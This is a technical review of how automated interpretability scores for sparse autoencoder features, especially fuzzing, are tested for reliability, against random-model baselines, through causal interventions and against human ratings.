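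Other SAE benchmarks also need a baseline. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an SAE with random directions still scored 0.744 on a test of how well a few features can predict a label. According to the paper, a reader could mistake this random SAE for a weak but meaningful one.

Neither EleutherAI nor Neuronpedia appears to have responded publicly to Chen's findings. Paulo and Belrose, who both worked on delphi, had already proposed testing features without explanations, but the way the examples are built could still leave clues in such a test. Anyone who runs a fuzzing test can check the position and number of marks without calling a language model, so there is little reason to publish a score without this check.

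## Checking that the score repeats

A score can depend on the explanation and still change the next time someone runs the test. Reliability is how consistently the same feature gets the same score, and validity is how well the score measures what people take it to measure. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, the rule that counts marks always gives the same examples the same score, but it doesn't use the explanation. A score that changes a lot between runs, though, is weak evidence about any single feature, and it can't agree closely with human ratings either.

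### Sampling error

Part of the variation arises because each run uses only a sample of the possible examples. With $n_+$ activating examples and $n_-$ distractors, and independent answers, the standard error of balanced accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac12\sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{n_+}+\frac{f(1-f)}{n_-}}$$

Suppose the scorer is right on 80% of activating examples and 80% of distractors. With 50 of each, the standard error of the score is 0.04, so about 95% of runs would score between 0.72 and 0.88. With 20 activating examples and 5 distractors, which Chen found to be typical of Neuronpedia's stored runs, the standard error is 0.10 and the range is 0.60 to 1.00. Two features' scores would have to be about 0.11 apart in the first design, and 0.28 apart in the second, to show a clear difference.

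Most of the error in the second design comes from having only five distractors. Testing 1,000 activating examples against the same five would lower it only to 0.09, while splitting the 25 examples into 13 of one kind and 12 of the other would lower it to 0.08. The scorer judges examples in batches and some windows overlap, so its mistakes aren't fully independent, and the true error is probably somewhat larger than the formula gives.

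Averages over many features are much less noisy than individual scores. An error of 0.10 per feature shrinks to less than 0.005 in an average over 500 features. A paper can therefore report a precise average even when the individual scores are very noisy.

The formula covers only the choice of test examples. Someone who repeats the whole pipeline may also use different text, show the explainer different passages, and get a different explanation.

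### Two measures of stability

The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares the differences between features with the changes in each feature's score from run to run:

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the features' stable scores, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score across runs. An ICC of 1 means each feature gets the same score in every run, and an ICC of 0 means the differences between features are all noise. By a common convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values of at least 0.75 are good.

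The ICC depends on how much scores vary between features, as well as on the test. In Paulo and colleagues' standard set-up, the middle half of fuzzing scores ran from 0.67 to 0.86, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.14. The table shows what the ICC would be with that standard deviation, and with a much smaller one of 0.03, if sampling error were the only source of noise. It assumes the scorer is right 80% of the time.

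| Activating examples and distractors | Standard error | ICC, wide spread (0.14) | ICC, narrow spread (0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 20 and 5 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.08 |

So a test with 50 examples of each kind could look excellent on one set of features and poor on another, even if the amount of noise were the same in both.

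The other measure is for people who want to pick out the best-explained features. Top-$k$ Jaccard overlap takes the $k$ highest-scoring features from each of two runs and divides the number on both lists by the number on at least one. Lift divides this by the overlap to expect from random lists, which for $N$ features is about

$$\frac{k}{2N-k}$$

With 267 features and lists of ten, random lists have an expected overlap of 0.019. If two lists share three features, they contain 17 distinct features, so the overlap is 3/17 and the lift is about 9. Identical lists would have a lift of 52. A lift of 9 is far better than chance, but seven of the top ten features change in the second run.

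### Varying one part of the pipeline at a time

Van der Ben and colleagues used both measures to test simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. They studied SAEs for Pythia-160M, a small English-language model, and Apertus-8B, a larger multilingual one, and aimed for about 250 active features in each experiment. Gemini Flash did all the scoring. They changed four things, one at a time:

- The corpus was the Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or GitHub code.
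- For each of five draws, they picked ten passages at random from a feature's 100 strongest and generated a new explanation and new scores.
- The explainer was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- For the paraphrases, Gemini Flash reworded each explanation three times, and they scored all four versions on the same passages.

The table gives the ICCs, with 95% intervals for fuzzing, and the lift for lists of ten.

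| Change | Model | Fuzzing ICC | Detection ICC | Fuzzing lift | Detection lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.15) | 0.15 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Corpus | Apertus | 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.12) | 0.41 | 1.7 | 9.2 |
| Draw | Pythia | 0.35 (0.28 to 0.41) | 0.18 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| Draw | Apertus | 0.16 (0.08 to 0.23) | 0.07 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.30 (−0.13 to 0.65) | 0.75 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
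| Explainer | Apertus | 0.13 (−0.13 to 0.37) | 0.85 | 8.6 | 6.1 |
| Paraphrase | Pythia | 0.24 (0.03 to 0.50) | 0.82 | 9.2 | 42.9 |
| Paraphrase | Apertus | 0.27 (0.11 to 0.43) | 0.93 | 12.1 | 43.8 |

All eight fuzzing ICCs are poor. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing is "unreliable across all conditions" and should not serve as a stand-alone measure. They consider detection the most stable of the four scores.

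Comparing the explanations wouldn't have revealed these problems. For one Pythia feature, all five draws produced nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The fuzzing score was 0.60 once and 0.55 the other four times.

### Whether fuzzing is as unreliable as that

The verdict is too broad, because under a new draw fuzzing had the highest ICC of the four scores on both models, and the highest lift. Simulation and purity had slightly negative ICCs, which can happen when scores vary more between runs on the same feature than between features.

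Some of fuzzing's lead over simulation and purity comes from shifts in those two scores' averages between draws. On Pythia, the average simulation score was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another, a gap too large to be chance with more than 200 features. The same numbered draws also produced the highest and lowest averages on Apertus, at 0.46 and −0.13. Purity's averages also rose and fell together on the two models. One possible cause is a shared random seed that picks passages of the same rank, in the same order, for every feature. Such a shift lowers the ICC even if every feature moves by the same amount. Average detection and fuzzing scores hardly moved between draws, so fuzzing's lead over detection is better evidence of its repeatability.

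The ICCs are also low because the scorer barely beat guessing. Its average fuzzing score was between 0.51 and 0.57 in every condition. Paulo and colleagues report a median of 0.76 in their standard set-up and 0.55 for an SAE with random weights. If explanations hardly help the scorer with any feature, the features' scores will differ little, and most of the differences will be noise.

The implementation may partly explain why fuzzing did so badly here. Van der Ben and colleagues describe fuzzing as a test within activating sequences, so the wrong marks are presumably on inactive tokens of activating text. In 2024, EleutherAI found that its scorer couldn't recognise wrong marks of this kind. Van der Ben and colleagues also describe "masked" tokens whose originals the scorer has to judge, but in the prompt the tokens are marked and the scorer has to judge whether the marks are right. The prompt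 repeats Paulo and colleagues' instructions without their worked examples.

The test also seems to have been small. Van der Ben and colleagues don't give example counts for fuzzing, but every individual fuzzing score in their appendix is 0.50, 0.55 or 0.60, which would fit ten examples of each kind, as in their detection test. Random guessing on 20 examples would give scores with a standard deviation of 0.11. The standard deviation in the draws was only about 0.04, which suggests that the scorer gave nearly the same answer for every example. If it accepted every correct mark and 90% of the wrong ones, for example, the average would be 0.55 and the standard deviation 0.05.

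In absolute terms, the scores repeated quite well across draws. An ICC of 0.35 and a standard deviation of about 0.045 imply that a new draw typically moved a Pythia feature's score by less than 0.04. That is less than the effect of one changed answer, which moves the score by 0.05 when there are ten examples of each kind. The ranking was poor because the features' stable scores differed by even less than a new draw typically moved them.

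This kind of stability can mean little. The explainer described one Apertus feature as titles and headings on the Pile, the passive voice on Wikipedia, and assembly language on GitHub, yet the feature's fuzzing score was 0.50 on all four corpora.

The paraphrase result is harder to dismiss, because the passages stayed the same and only the wording changed, yet scores typically moved by 0.08 to 0.09. The spread between features was also about twice as wide as in the draws, so a narrow spread explains less of the low ICC. The same rewordings affected detection little. Its top ten on Pythia kept about nine features from one version to the next, compared with about three for fuzzing. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases, the fuzzing ICC was similar at 0.33, though with an interval from −0.16 to 0.68.

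Van der Ben and colleagues infer that fuzzing responds to surface wording instead of meaning. That may be right, but an uncertain scorer could produce the same result. If the evidence for "yes" and "no" is almost equal, any small change or random sampling of the scorer's output can reverse the answer. None of the four experiments scored the same explanation on the same examples twice, so we can't tell how much of the change in scores came from the wording.

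The explainer comparison is weaker evidence than its low ICCs suggest. It involved only two explainers, and the interval on Pythia runs from −0.13 to 0.65, so reliability there could be anywhere from none to moderate.

Some of the score changes between corpora may also be real. A Pythia feature active on infections got an explanation about bacteria on the Pile and one about computer viruses on GitHub. A feature can have a clear pattern in one kind of text and a vague one in another, and a good test should then give it different scores. Van der Ben and colleagues accept this, but point out that ICCs stayed poor even between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text.

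Small samples add to the uncertainty. The corpora had 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens each, about a thirtieth of the text that Paulo and colleagues used. Of the 258 Pythia features that were active on the Pile, only 143 had ten activating sequences. A feature with fewer sequences provides less evidence for writing its explanation and for scoring it.

The study is good evidence that fuzzing can't rank features when the scorer is close to guessing. It doesn't show how reliable fuzzing is with 100 examples of each kind and a median score of 0.76. If sampling error were the only source of variation in that design, the ICC would be about 0.96, but new explanations and rewordings would lower it by an unknown amount. Running several draws of the design would show how reliable it is.

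### Pipeline choices and SAE design

Van der Ben and colleagues mainly conclude that pipeline choices affect scores more than SAE design does. They divided the variance among the four pipeline choices and the three SAE designs they compared.

| Source | Fuzzing, Pythia | Fuzzing, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 48% | 29% | 60% | 46% |
| Draw | 11% | 8% | 20% | 17% |
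| Explainer | 11% | 6% | 11% | 9% |
| Paraphrase | 29% | 57% | 8% | 13% |
| SAE design | 0% | 0% | 1% | 15% |

These percentages don't seem comparable. Paraphrasing changed the average fuzzing score on Pythia by at most 0.004, so its 29% must come mostly from individual features whose scores rose or fell. Different SAEs have different features, which nobody can match one to one, so the effect of SAE design can appear only as a difference between averages. Noise in individual scores largely cancels in an average, so the table exaggerates how much pipeline choices matter to someone who compares SAEs by their averages.

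The conclusion still holds for fuzzing if we look only at averages. The three designs differed by 0.009 on Pythia and 0.004 on Apertus. Five draws from a single design differed by 0.009 on Pythia and 0.006 on Apertus, and the four corpora differed by 0.039 on Pythia. Someone comparing two of these SAEs on one draw couldn't tell a better design from a lucky sample. But with scores this close to 0.5, the designs had little room to differ.

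Larger gaps between scores are safer to interpret. For Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues report a median fuzzing score of 0.76 for the SAE with 131,000 features, 0.73 for one with 16,000, and 0.62 for the model's neurons, counting only the 32 most active on each token. The 0.14 gap between the larger SAE and the neurons is several times larger than any shift in the averages above. The 0.03 gap between the two SAEs is smaller than the difference between corpora, so it supports a conclusion only if both SAEs went through the same pipeline.

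### Changing the scorer

Van der Ben and colleagues used only Gemini Flash as the scorer, so their results don't show the effect of changing it. The table gives Paulo and colleagues' comparison of three scorers in more detail, with the interquartile range across features in brackets after each median.

| Scorer | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.70 (0.60–0.81) | 0.70 (0.59–0.81) |
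| Llama 70B | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 (0.66–0.88) | 0.72 (0.58–0.87) |

The two Llama models' fuzzing scores differ by 0.06, which is larger than any gap between SAE designs in van der Ben and colleagues' study. Claude's scores were more spread out than Llama 70B's on both tests, so Claude seems to have separated good explanations from bad ones more sharply.

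Models that do equally well in one pipeline can differ in another. On the 500 GPT-2 features that Chen examined, the average score was 0.864 with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the scorer and 0.812 with Llama 3.1 70B. Sampling error can't plausibly explain a difference of 0.05 between these averages, but for a single feature with 20 activating examples and 5 distractors, a gap that size would be only half the standard error. Chen also recomputed the scores from the stored answers, and for 112 of the 1,001 runs the result differed from the score on Neuronpedia's website.

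A change of scorer can shift every score and still leave the ranking mostly unchanged. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a training method for SAEs, re-scored its features with GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. The two sets of automated interpretability scores correlated above 0.81 for every method compared. This suggests that two strong judges would rank features in a broadly similar order, although the test didn't use fuzzing. A correlation doesn't reveal a shift that affects all features equally, so scores are comparable only if they come from the same scorer.

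### Running the check and reporting it

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a Stability Check to run before treating a difference in scores as a difference between SAEs:

1. Choose one part of the pipeline to vary. They recommend the random draw, because it is the cheapest to repeat and often the least stable.
2. Run the evaluation several times, changing only that part.
3. Compute the ICC. If it is below 0.5, treat the scores as unreliable and repeat the test under other conditions.
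4. Compute the top-$k$ Jaccard lift for each pair of runs. If it is below 2, the list of best features is unlikely to survive another run.
5. If either check fails, avoid comparisons with other papers unless the pipelines are the same.

They describe passing as a minimum condition for a reliable comparison but accept that an ICC below the usual thresholds can be good enough for some purposes. In their own experiments, fuzzing failed the ICC threshold all eight times. With lists of ten, fuzzing and detection each passed the lift threshold seven times out of eight. The lift threshold is lenient. With 267 features, two lists of ten that share a single feature already have a lift of 2.8. Ties, which are common when scores move in steps of 0.05, also raise the lift if a program breaks them by feature number, because it then puts the same features on the list each time.

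Scoring the same explanations twice on the same examples would also show how much the scorer varies by itself. Reporting the standard deviations between and within features alongside the ICC would show whether a low ICC came from a noisy test or from features with similar scores. At 2024 prices for Llama 70B, scoring 100 features five times with 200 examples each would cost about $7.

Their Minimum Reporting Checklist can also serve as a set of steps:

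1. Name the corpus, and give its size and the kind of text it contains.
2. Give the number of activating examples and how they were chosen, such as ten at random from the strongest 100.
3. Give the number of independent draws, and acknowledge it as a limitation if there was only one.
4. Name the explainer and its version.
5. Report the ICC, the top-$k$ Jaccard lift, or both.

For fuzzing, the list should also include the scorer, the number of distractors and the placement of the wrong marks. Without these, a reader can't calculate the sampling error or tell whether a score near 0.5 came from bad explanations or from a test the scorer couldn't do.

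## Testing a high score against random models and causal effects

A fuzzing score can be reproducible and depend on the explanation without showing that the language model learned anything. The word "vegetables" always enters a network as the same vector, so an SAE might find a "vegetables" feature even in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues tested this by running the same pipeline on trained Pythia models and on copies with random weights. If high scores came only from learned computation, the random copies should score close to chance.

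### Trained and random models side by side

The models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on five variants of each model. The variants differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. Each SAE was trained on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. It had 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions and kept the 32 largest coefficients per token.

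| Variant | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | trained |
| Re-randomised throughout | random, as above | random, but the same for every occurrence of a token |
| Step 0 | the model's real starting weights | the real starting embeddings |
| Noise control | trained | a new random vector for every occurrence of a token |

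Llama 3.1 70B then explained and scored 100 randomly chosen features per SAE. At 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing ROC curves of the trained model and the three random versions overlapped, while the control's curve stayed near chance. The random versions scored relatively low at the smallest model sizes, and their gap with the trained model narrowed as size increased. But at all sizes, their scores were broadly closer to the trained model's than to the control's.

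Heap and colleagues show the averages by layer only as plots, but they print the "Fuzz ROC" of 80 individual features from the largest model, two from each of eight layers for every variant. The table averages these scores separately for the earlier and later layers. It also gives the features' token entropy, which measures how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens.

| Variant | Fuzz ROC, layers 0–12 | Fuzz ROC, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
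|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomised throughout | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Each average covers only eight features, so differences of less than about 0.1 could easily be due to chance. Still, nothing here suggests that the trained model scores higher overall. In the later layers, where one would expect its most abstract features, it scored lower than all three random versions.

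The code behind these scores is based on delphi, so the marks themselves might give away the answer. The control makes this less likely, because if the scorer had relied only on the position or number of marks, the control's features should also have scored above chance. The random models' high scores therefore probably depend on their explanations. But the control is easy to beat. Giving a token a new random vector each time leaves almost no stable link between the text and the activations, so hardly any explanation could succeed.

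SAEs trained on ten times as much text gave similar results on two of the models, as did SAEs of other sizes and sparsities on Pythia-160M. On Pythia-1B, a very small SAE with four active features per token was clearly worse at reconstructing the activations but had similar interpretability scores. However, the experiments cover only one family of models, one dataset and one scorer.

### Why random networks produce easy features

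Heap and colleagues expected the random models' features to be simpler, and devised token entropy to check. For each token $v$, they add up the feature's activation on $v$ over the examples shown to the explainer, which gives a total $A_v$. The entropy is then

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v,\qquad p_v=\frac{A_v}{\sum_w A_w}$$

A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0. With natural logarithms, an even split between two tokens gives 0.69, and a 90% to 10% split gives 0.33. The published values seem to be rescaled, because features active on a different token in nearly every example get only about 0.5.

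Entropy rises from layer to layer in the trained models but stays low in the random ones, so the random models' features remain tied to one or a few tokens at every layer. One such feature, active on "vegetables", scored 0.96, and another, active on the ampersand, scored 1.00. Fuzzing is easy for these features because the scorer only has to check whether the marked token is the one in the explanation.

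A short derivation shows why a random network might keep such features intact. Suppose the input is a combination of sparse features, $x=Dz+\varepsilon$, where $z$ holds the few active coefficients, the columns of $D$ are the features' directions and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)z+W\varepsilon$$

The directions change but the coefficients don't, so an SAE may still be able to find the new directions. Real networks also have nonlinear steps. In toy experiments, passing data through a small random network seemed to make the data even sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random transformers mostly preserve the sparse structure of text or add to it.

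Trained and random models differ more clearly in how score and entropy relate. In random models, features with higher entropy tend to have lower scores. The trained model shows a weaker version of this trend, but some of its features are high on both. One is active on parts of the names of film actors such as Angelina Jolie and Lena Dunham, with an entropy of 0.64 and a score of 0.90. Of the 48 printed features from random models, only two have an entropy above 0.3, and they scored 0.62 and 0.66.

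Entropy is a rough guide to abstractness, though. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes an SAE with over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in different contexts. A feature for "the" in mathematical prose has low entropy, but the model has to recognise mathematical prose to compute it. The noise control, by contrast, has high entropy because its features follow no pattern.

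Some of the random models' high scores also went to explanations that few people would call a concept. "A set of nouns including core, literature, meals, and fog" scored 0.92. "Polite expressions of gratitude" scored 0.95, although the strongest examples printed beside it are of the fragment "cou" in words like "couple" and the French "parcourez". The feature may well be active on expressions of gratitude in weaker examples, but someone who saw only the explanation and the score would not know that it responds most strongly to a word fragment.

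### Two ways to read the result

One could conclude that fuzzing fails a basic sanity check, because a method that gives similar results for a trained network and a random one can't provide evidence about what training produced. This objection applies to any paper that reports a high average fuzz ROC as a sign that its SAE has found the model's concepts, unless the paper also reports a random baseline.

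Alternatively, the score may be right. "Vegetables" is an accurate explanation of a feature that is active on "vegetables", and the score doesn't depend on how the network came to have that feature. Heap and colleagues allow for this, since even a random network transforms its input, and an SAE might describe that transformation faithfully. They also say they aren't claiming that SAEs capture nothing more from trained models than from random ones.

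The entropy results mostly favour the second reading, but the two readings are compatible because fuzzing can be a reasonable test of an explanation even if it is a poor test of whether the feature reflects learning. Averaging the scores is a problem because it counts single-token and abstract features equally, although single-token features are easier to score well on.

Anyone who wants to make claims about learning can run the baseline on their own model by randomising its weights, training a new SAE at the same layer, and applying the same pipeline to both models. Comparing features of similar entropy would be more informative than comparing averages, because having many single-token features can raise a model's average. Heap and colleagues needed about an hour per variant for the smallest model and 70 hours for the largest, using one A100 graphics card.

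### Earlier results that seem to disagree

Bricken and colleagues had already compared a trained model with a random one, and reached a more favourable conclusion. They took a one-layer transformer, shuffled the entries within each weight matrix, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of the features were active on single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and the team couldn't find interpretations that made much sense. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone.

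Heap and colleagues cite the work of Bricken and colleagues as a case where automated scores did separate random from trained models, though its argument about the shuffled model relies on reading that model's features by hand. The two studies agree that random networks give many single-token features but disagree about whether the scores differ between random and trained models. Model size may be part of the reason, since the gap was also wider in the smaller Pythia models. Bricken and colleagues also used the activations of a layer's neurons rather than the residual stream, which carries each token's embedding forward directly and so probably makes single-token features easier to find.

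Chess is another apparent exception. Heap and colleagues mention earlier work in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because a rare word often stands for a specific concept, so concepts are already fairly sparse in the text itself. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, needn't be rare.

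### Random parts inside the autoencoder

A different baseline keeps the trained language model but uses a random SAE. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, the random SAE had a median fuzzing score of 0.55, compared with 0.76 for the trained one. Fuzzing scores can therefore distinguish a trained SAE from a completely untrained one, though not always a trained language model from a random one.

The contrast is much weaker when only part of the SAE is random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while restricting one component. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the directions that rebuild the activations. They tested three restrictions:

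- With a frozen decoder, the directions stay at their random starting values.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.
- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine which text activates each feature stay random, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder can learn.

The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Their scores were also close for predicting labels from a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and for making targeted edits to the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). The interpretability comparison comes from a single training run, so the 0.03 gap has no error bar.

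The headline figures appear to be for the soft-frozen version, which is less random than it sounds. A direction $d$ at the limit of the constraint has the form

$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is its random starting direction and $u$ can be any unit vector at right angles to $r$. Training can choose $u$ freely, so the feature can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction. That is far more than chance would give in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

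Fuzzing also depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder restricts the encoder only indirectly, so a good fuzzing score from a frozen-decoder model isn't very surprising. Freezing the encoder is the stricter comparison for fuzzing. Korznikov and colleagues describe all three versions as competitive with full training.

| Language model | SAE | Interpretability score | Source |
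|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | 0.76 | Paulo and colleagues |
| Trained | entirely random | 0.55 | Paulo and colleagues |
| Trained | trained | 0.90 | Korznikov and colleagues |
| Trained | partly random | 0.87 | Korznikov and colleagues |
| Trained | trained | 0.85 | Heap and colleagues, 16 printed features |
| Random | trained | 0.84 to 0.87 | Heap and colleagues, 16 printed features per version |

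These scores are comparable only within each source. Together they suggest that an SAE needs some training to score high, but not much, and that the language model may not need to be trained at all.

### Features that are easier to explain by their effects

Fuzzing tests an explanation of when a feature is active, but not of what the feature does. Bricken and colleagues point out that a feature's effects are better evidence about the model, because an SAE learns from activations alone, without information about how later parts of the network use them. If raising a feature changes the output in the way its explanation suggests, a correlation in the training text can't fully account for the match.

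In one test, a language model was given explanations based on a feature's activations and asked which tokens the feature would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for SAE features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. A feature's inputs and outputs are closely linked in a one-layer model, but in a deeper model, what activates a feature may not predict its effect on the output.

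Paulo and colleagues call a feature an output feature if it causes some easily described property of the model's output. Their example is the earlier "reputation" feature in Gemma 2 9B, which is active wherever words about reputation are likely to come next. One word is enough to describe its effect, but explaining its inputs would require describing much of the computation the model uses to predict those words.

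They score such features by intervention. For each feature, they cut 40 passages off at the first token where the feature is active. Ten go to the explainer, which sees the next tokens whose probability rises most when the feature is stronger and summarises them in a phrase such as "numbers". On the other 30, Gemma writes up to eight more tokens, once normally and once with the feature raised. The score measures how much more likely the explanation $z$ seems to a language model after reading the altered text $i$ than after reading the normal text $g$:

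$$S=\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z\mid i)-\log p(z\mid g)\right]$$

If the explanation "numbers" has a probability of 1% after the normal text and 4% after the altered text, that pair contributes $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The intervention must have a fixed strength, because a strong enough intervention makes the model produce the same output every time, which is trivial to describe. Paulo and colleagues adjust each intervention until it shifts the next-token probabilities by a set amount.

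Features from a trained SAE scored higher on this test than features from a random one, whose effects stayed uninterpretable even in late layers. The real explanations also scored higher than shuffled ones. Scores rose towards the end of the network, probably because features there are closer to the output.

At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. On average, the features that were hardest to explain by their inputs were somewhat easier to explain by their effects. Paulo and colleagues take this as evidence that some features with low fuzzing scores are output features.

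The evidence for that is at most suggestive, because the correlation is weak and largely disappears in the early layers, where all intervention scores are small, and in the last layer, where the reason is unclear. The two scores also test different explanations of each feature, one written from its inputs and the other from its effects. A low fuzzing score is therefore a reason to check a feature's effects before discarding it, but many low-scoring features may have no simple explanation of either kind.

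### Whether higher-scoring SAEs steer better

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a feature's direction to its activations as it writes. One might expect steering with a clearly explained feature to produce text about the thing explained. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility* tests this with 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. Its interpretability score is SAEBench's, which uses detection, so the results apply to fuzzing only by analogy.

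To steer with feature $f$, one adds a multiple of its decoder direction $v_f$ to the activation vector:

$$x^{\text{steer}}=x+\alpha\,m_f\,v_f$$

Here $m_f$ is a typical scale for the feature, such as its maximum activation, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. A language model then gives the output three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings and is zero if any of them is zero, so a text that keeps repeating the concept and ignores the user's request would score zero.

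Across the 90 SAEs, the rank correlation between interpretability and steering (Kendall's tau) was 0.298, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42. This means that, ignoring ties, the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The correlation varied a lot with sparsity. It was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, 0.18 at 160 and 320, and slightly negative at 520 and 820. The SAEs in most fuzzing studies have between 30 and 66 active features, so 0.54 may be the more relevant figure for them, though it comes from only 15 SAEs. The correlation also varied by type of SAE, from −0.20 to 0.42.

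A weak relationship between the two scores makes sense. The interpretability score depends on the encoder, which determines when a feature is active, while steering uses only the decoder's direction. Training links the encoder and decoder, but a feature can be easy to recognise in text and still have little influence on the model's output.

The paper then selects features by how much raising them changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved steering by 52.5% on average over the best previous selection method. Among the selected features, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero. The selection could explain part of that drop, since picking only strong features leaves less variation in steering. Someone who wants to steer a model would do better to measure each candidate feature's effect on the output than to choose the features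 with the best explanations.

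## Comparing the score with human judgement

A fuzzing score is used as a proxy for human understanding, but "understanding a feature" can mean at least four things. The table applies each meaning to the invented feature that is active on the word "bank" when it means a riverbank.

| What a person can do | Example |
|---|---|
| Judge whether an explanation fits | A reader agrees that "words about riversides" describes the marked "bank". |
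| Sort examples | A reader accepts a mark on a river's "bank" and rejects marks on other words. |
| Write an explanation | Someone sees a few examples and writes "the edge of a river". |
| Predict or use the feature | Someone writes a new sentence and correctly expects the feature to be active on it. |

Someone might agree that an explanation fits every example they see but not know which other sentences activate the feature. Another person might spot the pattern at once but struggle to put it into words. The studies that compare automated scores with people test different abilities like these, so their results can't simply be combined.

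### Whether people think the explanation fits

Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well an explanation matched a text. The four options were "not related to the text", "vaguely related", "incomplete", and one for explanations that describe where the tokens are active. They used 700 texts and 81 explanations, and averaged the ratings over at least five texts per feature. The table shows how closely each automated score's ranking of the explanations matched the human ratings.

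| Score | Spearman correlation with ratings | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.56 to 0.79 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | 0.44 to 0.72 |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.43 to 0.72 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.13 to 0.52 |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.11 to 0.50 |

The paper doesn't give intervals, but one can estimate them from the number of explanations $n$ with Fisher's transformation:

$$z=\frac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad z\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

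For fuzzing, $r=0.69$ gives $z=0.848$, and the margin for 81 explanations is 0.222. Subtracting and adding this margin, then converting back to correlations, gives an interval of 0.56 to 0.79. The method gives intervals that are slightly too narrow for rank correlations.

A correlation of 0.69 means that if we pick two explanations at random, the one with the higher fuzzing score also has the higher human rating about three times out of four. The score is therefore useful for comparing groups of explanations, but it is often wrong about individual ones.

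Fuzzing clearly did better than embedding and surprisal scores, but its lead over simulation and detection is uncertain. All the scores cover the same 81 explanations, so checking whether the intervals overlap is too strict a test. If fuzzing and simulation correlate at 0.75, as they did in the larger sample of 800, the gap between 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.60 for simulation is still only about 1.5 standard errors.

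We also can't judge from the intervals how good a correlation of 0.69 is. That depends on how closely human raters agree with each other, and Paulo and colleagues don't report this or the number of raters. Fuzzing does about as well as another person would if two raters would correlate at only 0.7 with each other, but much worse if they would correlate at 0.95.

The ratings may also share a weakness with the score. The top rating refers to the activation of the tokens, which suggests that people saw only texts in which the feature was active. If so, the explanation "the word stop" would get full marks for a feature that is active only on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", just as it would in a fuzzing test with random distractors. People and scorer would then agree partly because neither was shown texts that contain "stop" but don't activate the feature.

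Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison with newer scorers or harder distractors. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers who had worked with SAEs reviewed 40 features, but the paper compares their judgements with a different score, on a scale from 1 to 5.

### Whether people can do the scorer's task

A more direct test is to give people the same examples as the scorer and compare the answers. *RouterInterp* (2026) does this for a different kind of explanation, which describes how mixture-of-experts models route each token to a few of many sub-networks. Two people and a language model separately gave each example a yes-or-no label. The two people agreed with each other on 81% of examples, while people and the model agreed on 86%.

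Some of this agreement would occur by chance, which Cohen's kappa removes:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

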